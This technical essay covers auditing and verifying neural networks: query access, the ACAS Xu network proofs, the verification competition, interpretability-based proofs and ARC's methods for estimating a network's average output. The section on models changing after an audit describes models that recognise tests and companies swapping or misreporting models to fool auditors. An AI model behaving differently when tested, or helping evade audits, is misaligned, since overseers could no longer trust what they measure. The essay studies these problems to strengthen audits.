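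One of these problems is counting *cliques*, groups of people in a network who all know one another. Counting large cliques seems to take an enormous amount of work, but it becomes easy for someone who can ask for the number of slightly smaller cliques. To count cliques of four, they can ask how many cliques of three there are among each person's acquaintances, then add up the answers and divide by four, because the total counts each clique once for each member.

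Suppose the right predictions depend on counting cliques of many sizes. An auditor can check the program's answers for cliques of three directly, then use them to check its answers for cliques of four, and so on. The full proof includes extra steps to cope with occasional wrong answers. This lets the auditor catch mistakes on problems they couldn't solve themselves. A file of past predictions would be unlikely to contain the smaller cases the auditor needs.

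Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should have at least query access. Their theorem supports this in principle, but it relies on an artificial example and unproven assumptions, and it concerns whether predictions match outcomes, not whether they are fair. It also does not measure how much queries would reveal about a real tool such as COMPAS. The dispute over age in COMPAS is a more practical argument for query access. Dwork and colleagues base their argument on a gap between sample access and oracle (query) access, so it does not show that auditors need the code as well.

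### What queries add in practice

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained other networks to audit them by estimating the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the auditing network, and how much access it had to the classifier's internals. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates more than access to the internals did.

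The result was different when the auditor had to detect cheating by a developer who sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the internal activations was decisive in that test. The classifiers in the fairness test had only five inputs, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large models. But the pattern makes sense, because an auditor can calculate an average directly from outputs but needs something else to check them against if they might be false.

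Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, likewise treats black-box access as the minimum and argues that any further access should depend on the purpose of the audit. For example, having the weights would help an auditor find out whether further training would remove a language model's safeguards.

### Models that change after the audit

All these methods depend on the auditor testing the same model that the public uses. Some language models can recognise a test, and a company could give auditors different answers or replace the model after the audit.

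Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a company that answers every query honestly, then replaces its model with one that gives the same answers to those queries but may differ on everything else. An auditor who repeats the old queries will not detect the change. The researchers ask how far the gap between two groups' approval rates could have moved.

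The answer depends on how flexible the model is. If it can fit any pattern of decisions at all, the answers for some applicants reveal nothing about the others. The approval gap can run from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the auditor has queried a share a of one group and b of the other, the new gap could still lie anywhere in a range of width

2 − (a + b).

After the auditor has asked about a tenth of each group, the range is 1.8, so the audit has ruled out very little. The formula depends on how many people the auditor asked about in each group, not on which people, so no choice of queries can do better than a random one.

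Simpler models leave less room for change. In the two-unit network, three runs were enough to determine every output. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision tree on three datasets, with audits that covered a tenth of the people. On income records for about 22,000 people, the linear models and simple networks left little room for manipulation, while some trees left almost the whole range of manipulation possible. On a dataset of only 395 students, even the simple models could fit the data closely enough to be hard to audit.

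An auditor can learn from the training code what kind of model a company uses. If it is a simple kind, each answer the model gives limits what it could answer for many other inputs. Knowing the kind of model helps much less with the flexible models that companies commonly use.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing* that larger audits limit how much a company can change its model's decisions outside the audit, but do not rule out such changes. Their worst case is a company with unlimited computing power that can alter any of these decisions. The changes were smaller when they tested real types of model.

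Theorems about replacing a model concern what an old audit can guarantee, not how well random testing measures the current model. An auditor who returns with new random inputs can measure the replacement just as well as the original. If a company provides a special interface for audits, the auditor can also check whether some of its answers match those from the public one, a check that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses. Buolamwini and Gebru had less reason to worry about such a mismatch, because they used the same interface as ordinary developers and did not send the companies their results until December 2017, months after the tests.

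## An aircraft collision-avoidance network verified from its weights

The audits of face classifiers measured how often a model makes mistakes. Engineers who certify a system that steers aircraft need to know that certain mistakes never happen, and passing tests can't establish that. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, obtained such guarantees for a set of learned models by analysing their weights.

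The models were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which worried them because certified onboard computers have little memory. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft come too close in height (nine possibilities). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

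Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if those were a random sample of real encounters and none ended in failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 500,000, by the rule of three.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and had their program, Reluplex, search for inputs that violated them. If the program shows that no input violates a property, that property is true for the whole range of inputs.

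| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | True on 41, unfinished on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | True on 1, false on 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Other aircraft close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | True | 7.8 |
| 4. Other aircraft close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | True | 3.5 |
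| 5. Other aircraft near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | True | 5.4 |
| 6. Other aircraft far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | True | 50.1 |
| 7. Large difference in height: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large difference in height after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11.1 |
| 9. Other aircraft near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | True | 27.7 |
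| 10. Other aircraft far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | True | 5.5 |

The counterexample to property 8 lies in a region where the other aircraft is behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction, 100 seconds before the two come too close in height. Somewhere in that region, the network gives advice that is neither "weak left" nor "clear of conflict" and disagrees with the original table. Running the network in simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. The developers planned to retrain the network.

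### Interval bounds and case splitting

The two-unit network that computes exclusive-or is small enough to show how such a proof works. Its output is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the two inputs. Suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to know the range of the output.

The quickest method is to calculate the range of each unit's output in turn. The sum s lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too. The second unit receives s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The network's output is therefore at least 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

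These *interval bounds* of [−2, 2] are correct but loose. An output of −2 would need s to be 0 for the first unit and 2 for the second, but both units receive the same s. The engineer can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem at s = 1, where the second unit switches on. The output is s up to that point and 2 − s beyond it, which are the two straight sides of the tent described earlier. Both stay between 0 and 1 for these inputs, so the exact range is [0, 1].

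The proof covers infinitely many inputs with two short calculations. It needed only one split because s is never negative, so the first unit can't be off.

In a larger network, each case is a set of linear constraints, and a standard procedure called the simplex method can check whether they can all hold at once. Reluplex extends simplex to ReLU units. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them be inconsistent temporarily, and corrects them as it searches. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after correcting that unit five times. Tighter bounds on the variables also make many splits unnecessary. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

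With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while the best of five existing solvers solved three.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex explored only a tiny fraction of these, but Katz and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that no method will always be fast. They argued that finding an input that violates a property is *NP-complete*. This means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, here with one forward pass, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which researchers have failed to find for decades.

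The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of n conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false meets them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can test this condition:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

For each condition, the result is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly check whether the output can reach n could therefore quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

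This works only if each input is exactly or nearly 0 or 1, and the published proof fails to ensure that. It adds two ReLU units per input to exclude values in between, but the requirement it places on them excludes nothing. With every input at ½, all the conditions would count as true, so every puzzle would seem to have a solution. The theorem is still true, and the exclusive-or network can be used to repair the proof. When both its inputs are the same number x between 0 and 1, its output is 0 only if x is 0 or 1, so requiring that output to be 0 excludes the values in between.

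NP-completeness is a much milder obstacle than undecidability. A procedure exists that always finishes with the right answer, and the theorem doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify.

### Verification in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers at an annual competition. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The main-track winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems.

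The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools proved or disproved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. For property 1, Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network where it finished, whereas the French tool PyRAT proved the property for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample showing that property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time, is false. Graphics processors account for some of the speed-up.

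Better bounds account for much of the rest. The leading tools bound a unit's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. In the exclusive-or network, the second unit's output is never above s/2 when s lies between 0 and 2, so the network's output is at least s − 2(s/2) = 0. The unit's output is never below a(s − 1), for any slope a between 0 and 1. With a = ½, the network's output is at most s − (s − 1) = 1. These bounds give the exact range without splitting. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically and splits only when the resulting bounds are still too loose.

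The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it. But each property states only that changing certain pixels of one photograph, within a set limit, will not alter its classification. Katz and colleagues had tested this kind of *local robustness* on an ACAS Xu network. For one input, changing each number by up to 0.025 could not alter the advice, but changes of up to 0.05 could. Such a guarantee is much narrower than one about every aircraft approaching from the left. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, since the best tool settled only 38 of 60 problems that the organisers had chosen to be hard, all about much smaller image classifiers.

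Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. One had 955 such failures, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, and even the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. To catch such errors, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues offer a separate program that checks the proofs produced by a verifier called Marabou. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool.

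Rounding is another source of error. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct results. They checked property 2 on 36 networks and Reluplex found it true for one, but in 2026 at least five tools proved it for each of two. Either Reluplex was wrong about one network or the competition stated the property slightly differently. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) adds that a proof about ideal arithmetic does not certify the software that runs on the aircraft. It offers test problems that include rounding, for networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

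### Language models

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. But nobody can verify GPT-2's behaviour on all inputs, and the number of parameters is only part of the reason.

One difficulty is the number of possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a black-box verifier might have to try every text up to the chosen length, and concludes that verification is practical only for sets of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern. The number of inputs rules out exhaustive testing, but it doesn't rule out a faster method that analyses the weights.

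Such a shortcut is hard to find for language models because they use *attention*, which weighs the tokens of a text against one another by multiplying activations together and applying exponentials. Splitting a ReLU network into enough cases leaves only linear pieces, but attention stays curved however finely it is divided. Verifiers have to enclose the curves in approximate bounds, which tend to loosen from layer to layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning that any property they prove is true but they may fail to prove other true properties.

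Even small models that use attention are hard to verify. The 2026 competition included two such image classifiers, with about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 local properties for them. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this is weak evidence. The problem set leaves out cases with known counterexamples, so it can rarely expose a false proof, and ACT had given wrong answers on other sets.

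*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, its method certified 40 per cent of the 50 samples. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, because sampling had contradicted some certificates at a lower factor. A factor chosen this way makes the certificates more believable but does not make them proofs.

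### Choosing the properties

The main objection to verification is that a proof covers only what someone has written down. Nobody has a formula for "this photograph contains a cat", so the competition's image problems mostly test whether small changes to a picture alter the answer. A classifier that called every picture a cat would pass, because its answer would never change. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, deliberately write of "properties" instead of "specifications". Even proving all ten ACAS Xu properties would not prove that aircraft will avoid each other. That would also require an analysis of how the aircraft move when they follow the network's advice.

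People can also write down the wrong property. Property 2 stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It was false on nearly every network, although it had seemed reasonable. On reflection, the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. After advising a turn, they may therefore give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the danger is remote.

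Testers must also decide which outputs are wrong, but testing gives people a chance to notice odd behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid. A failed proof can do this too. For example, people noticed the networks' bias towards repeating their earlier outputs through the counterexamples to property 2.

Some useful properties can be checked without defining correct behaviour. The format that the competition introduced in 2026 can express questions about two networks at once, so an auditor with both sets of weights could ask whether a company's new model ever answers differently from the one that passed the audit. Given enough time, a verifier can settle this for two fixed ReLU networks, although Rice's theorem rules out a general method for all programs.

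### Reading a learned algorithm

A verifier can prove a property without anyone understanding how the network works. Researchers have also tried first working out the algorithm that a network has learned.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using only pairs of numbers and their answers, without giving it the rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

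The algorithm they found in it uses trigonometry. The network treats each number as an angle, with 360/113 or about 3.19 degrees to the hour. In the example, 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. The total, 401.4 degrees, points the same way as 41.4 degrees, which is 13 hours. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

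The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, but on a single clock its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several clocks that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores, which widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

Besides reading the weights, Nanda and colleagues ran altered copies of the network, removing either the clock speeds in their explanation or all the others. This let them follow how the algorithm developed during training. The network first memorised its examples and failed on new pairs, then much later began to get new pairs right quite suddenly, a pattern called *grokking*. The measurements inside the network had been improving steadily before the test scores jumped. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers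 usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures therefore would not have warned anyone of the jump the first time.

The training code also could not have revealed this algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports Zhong and colleagues' finding that transformers trained on this task can learn either of two algorithms, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza.

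### Turning explanations into proofs

A 113-hour clock has only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a computer can quickly check the network's answer to every one. Understanding how a network works is more valuable when there are too many inputs to run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether such understanding can make proofs shorter. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

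*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn an explanation E of a network with weights θ into a verifier program V, which calculates a bound:

V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of the network.

The bound must hold even if the explanation is poor. A bad explanation can make it uselessly low, but not false.

The length of a proof here is the amount of computation it takes. Suppose a network has to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on all 17 million or so inputs proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long. Proving that its accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes no computation but is uninformative. An explanation of how the network works can give a shorter proof than the first and a more useful bound than the second. If the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof could examine the 4,096 pairs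 of numbers to see how strongly the larger one outweighs the smaller, and then combine the worst cases.

Gross and colleagues built proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding and compared their length with the tightness of their bounds. They found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The tightness of a bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, which is useful because a plausible explanation of a network can easily be wrong. However, the networks were tiny, and the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof that dealt with copying.

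The biggest obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounts for. Suppose a hundred of these could each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to cover the case where they all push the same way, which would shift the score by 1. If their directions were random, the total shift would typically be 0.1 or less. This gap grows as errors build up through a network, until the guaranteed accuracy is far below the actual accuracy. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

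## Random neural networks whose average output was estimated without running them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has built its research programme around estimates of the kind that Gross and colleagues suggested. In May 2026 its researchers reported that they had estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input, and had done so more efficiently than sampling does (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

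A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function such as ReLU. The networks in this study had random weights, as networks do before training, so they did nothing useful. They are still a good test of the claim that learning a network's average behaviour requires running it many times.

### From one unit to two layers

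Suppose a single ReLU unit receives an input Z that follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is

E[ReLU(Z)] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The integral has an exact answer because z·e^(−z²/2) is the derivative of −e^(−z²/2). The output has a standard deviation of 0.584, so estimating its average from 10,000 runs instead would leave an error of about 0.006.

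If the unit's input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. This is enough to find the average output of the two-unit exclusive-or network when both its inputs are standard normal. Their sum is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the first unit averages 0.5642 and the second 0.1996. The network's average output is 0.5642 − 2 × 0.1996, or 0.165.

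The calculation gets harder with another layer. If the network's output goes into one more ReLU unit, that unit's input is no longer normally distributed, since it is exactly 0 half the time and never above 1. Treating it as normal, with the correct mean and variance, gives an average output of 0.262, but the true average is 0.215.

The average output is easier to estimate for wide networks. If a unit adds up 256 contributions, none of them dominant and most of them nearly unrelated, its input is close to normally distributed even if the contributions are not. The estimate then only has to account for small departures from the normal distribution.

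### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues do this with *cumulants*, numbers that summarise a distribution. A layer's first-order cumulants are its units' means, and its second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, including the joint lopsidedness of three different units. A normal distribution's cumulants are all zero from the third order upwards, so a layer's cumulants of those orders measure how far its values depart from normal.

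*Cumulant propagation* carries the cumulants through the network one layer at a time:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. This step is exact. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and similar rules hold for the higher orders.
3. Apply the ReLU. This step is approximate, because the cumulants of the outputs depend on infinitely many terms and the algorithm keeps only some of them.
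4. Repeat for each layer and return the mean at the output.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. A higher K usually gives a better estimate in a wide network but takes much more computation, since a layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4 billion fourth-order ones, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants that saves a factor of about n, the width of the network, when K is at least 3.

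The choice of terms in the third step matters a great deal. Take two units whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ. The covariance of their outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms, starting with ρ⁴.

For two different units in a layer of width 256, ρ is typically about 1/√256, or 1/16, so the later terms hardly matter. But the same formula with ρ = 1 gives the variance of a single unit's output. In that case the first two terms add up to 0.330, while the true value is 0.341, and widening the network doesn't close the gap. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

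The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and other researchers had used versions that stop at the second order. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center's researchers found the refinements only after making it their explicit goal to beat sampling.

### The theorem and its conditions

The algorithm estimates the average output of one particular network. The average across all random networks is zero, because each final-layer weight is as likely to be negative as positive.

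Sampling with 1/ε² runs gives a mean squared error of about ε². Each run takes on the order of n² operations, so the total cost is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches an error of the same order at a cost of order n/ε², which is n times less. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal.
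- The units apply polynomials, not ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe that the proof extends to other functions.
- The target ε² is at most of order 1/n², though it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

For larger values of ε², they prove only that the basic version of their algorithm matches sampling. At width 256, an ε² of 1/n² corresponds to about 65,000 runs, so the theorem shows no advantage for someone who needs only the accuracy of a hundred runs.

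The theorem concerns the estimate's average error over random draws of the weights. The error could be much larger for some networks, and a developer who chose the weights deliberately could look for one of them. Formal verification, by contrast, proves something about a particular network. The estimate is less certain than a proof, but it avoids the worst-case assumptions that weakened Gross and colleagues' guarantees.

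### How much computation it saved

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran each network about 17 billion times to find its true average output. They compared the algorithm with sampling, using the same number of arithmetic operations for both.

With 2 hidden layers and a width of 256, the better versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 4 layers, the advantage was around 10 to 100, and sometimes more than 100. With 8 layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

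These factors count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the algorithm often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it. Estimating the average without running the network can still take as much computation as thousands of forward passes, but the algorithm applies that computation to whole distributions instead of individual inputs.

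Like the proof about random rows of Rule 30, the method finds an average without predicting any individual output, so computational irreducibility does not rule it out.

### Rare events

*Low probability estimation* means estimating the chance of a rare output, such as a dangerous one. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their networks with a unit that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the unit's input is above 3.

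The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs would take. Its typical error was below 30 per cent even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would miss such an event 99 times in 100. If the event didn't occur in 5,695 runs, the rule of three would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,900 on its probability. The algorithm continued to beat every alternative tested until events were nearly a hundred times rarer than 1 in 570,000.

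It can do this because the shape of a distribution near its centre gives information about its tail. If an input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, the threshold of 3 is five standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it can be calculated as about 3 in 10 million without ever observing it happen. But a small error in the middle of the distribution becomes a large one in the tail. In this example, a standard deviation of 0.63 instead of 0.6 would more than triple the chance. A network with an unusual tail could make the method fail altogether.

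ARC ultimately wants to use the estimates in training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using sampled examples, so it can't teach a network to avoid a disaster that never comes up in the sample. Training on an estimate that included the chance of the disaster would adjust the weights to make it less likely. As a first trial, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer hold once the weights aren't random.

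### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that random networks are one instance of a general rule, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the *matching sampling principle*. The rule concerns *mechanistic estimates*, which people deduce from a network's weights instead of inferring from sampled runs. Roughly, the principle is that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same computation, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, but it need not make sense to a person.

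The post illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about three million runs by the post's estimate. That is optimistic, since each condition would occur only about once in a million runs. Estimating each probability to within 10 per cent would take 100 million runs per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

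The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. If the first condition always brought about the other two, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. No feasible number of runs could show that the conditions are independent down to 10⁻¹⁸, so the evidence would have to come from the network's structure, and an auditor who relied on such an estimate would be trusting the explanation of that structure.

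The first version of the principle allowed an explanation that simply stated the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen variants of the question. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", another part of the principle. The post illustrates the idea with a network that is initially assumed to output 0 but outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those hundred inputs and keep 0 for all the others until there was a structural reason to change it.

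The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a rough calculation predicts 50. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, and an explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten bits matter, and by luck the circuit outputs 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can list the ten bits so that the estimator can check every combination, which is more efficient than drawing inputs at random.

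This is a reasonable intuition but not a proof, and Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. The principle also guarantees only that a good explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. An auditor would need a stronger form, under which an algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains, in about the time that training takes.

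ARC has confirmed the principle in some special cases. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several other problems, none of which involves learned weights. One is estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logic puzzle.

With N random samples, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, so the sum of the errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. ARC's stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to keep this sum finite. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of this conjecture. They checked the counterexample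 with the proof assistant Lean, and they consider the main version of the conjecture very likely false too.

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, since matching sampling is easier than always beating it. ARC's loss is mainly practical, because a purely mathematical test for good estimators would have let AI systems search for them without anyone having to define "mechanistic". The test would have been imperfect anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often passes it. Hilton and colleagues call the counterexample a small piece of evidence against the principle, and regret spending about a person-year on a formal problem that AI could predictably have tackled for them.

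### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also invited outsiders to improve on its algorithm, explaining that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

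The contest platform AIcrowd ranked entries by mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget they used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. Each round's budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The table compares the networks with those in Wu and colleagues' main experiment.

| Networks | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' main experiment | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
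| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

The last column matters because Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers. If so, the limit on the third-order method's error is 8³, or 512, times higher for the Phase 1 networks than for the four-layer ones. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced in June that the depth had quadrupled since the warm-up while the width stayed the same, which made the problem especially hard for cumulant propagation.

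AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. An entrant on AIcrowd's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but the final results do not seem to have come out by early December.

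*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entrants' published write-ups, calls methods that pass means, variances and higher cumulants through the layers "closed as a competitor". One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. Its fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Part of the trouble is that, with weights of this size, the network neither damps nor amplifies an error in the estimated mean, so errors accumulate as each of the 32 layers adds its own.

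The successful entries ran the networks, but they did much more than simple black-box sampling. A ReLU network without added constants doubles its output when its input doubles, so entrants could average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams independently chose the same set of about 66,000 evenly spread directions. In one comparison, ordinary random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a set of this kind. Teams also used the weights and short pilot runs to find units that were almost always off, and left them out to reduce computation. Someone with only black-box access couldn't use all of these methods.

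The entrant jamesrahenry compiled the survey with the help of a language model and added later write-ups in an update. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one team's purely mechanistic method cut the error of ARC's third-order algorithm by 77 per cent at 32 layers. The method was still about eight times less accurate than the best kind of sampling on the same networks. The team had more success combining the two approaches. It ran the network on chosen inputs, compared the averages at the ninth layer with a mechanistic estimate, and used the difference to correct the final answer, which reduced the error by about 18 per cent.

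jamesrahenry's own measurements support ARC's claim that width helps. With a much smaller budget, equal to about 512 runs at width 256, a mechanistic method and plain sampling were roughly level at 32 layers. At width 1,024, the mechanistic method stayed ahead to about 48 layers or more. Sampling gains more from the contest's larger budget, because its error keeps falling with every extra run, whereas a mechanistic method of fixed order is stuck with the error of its approximation.

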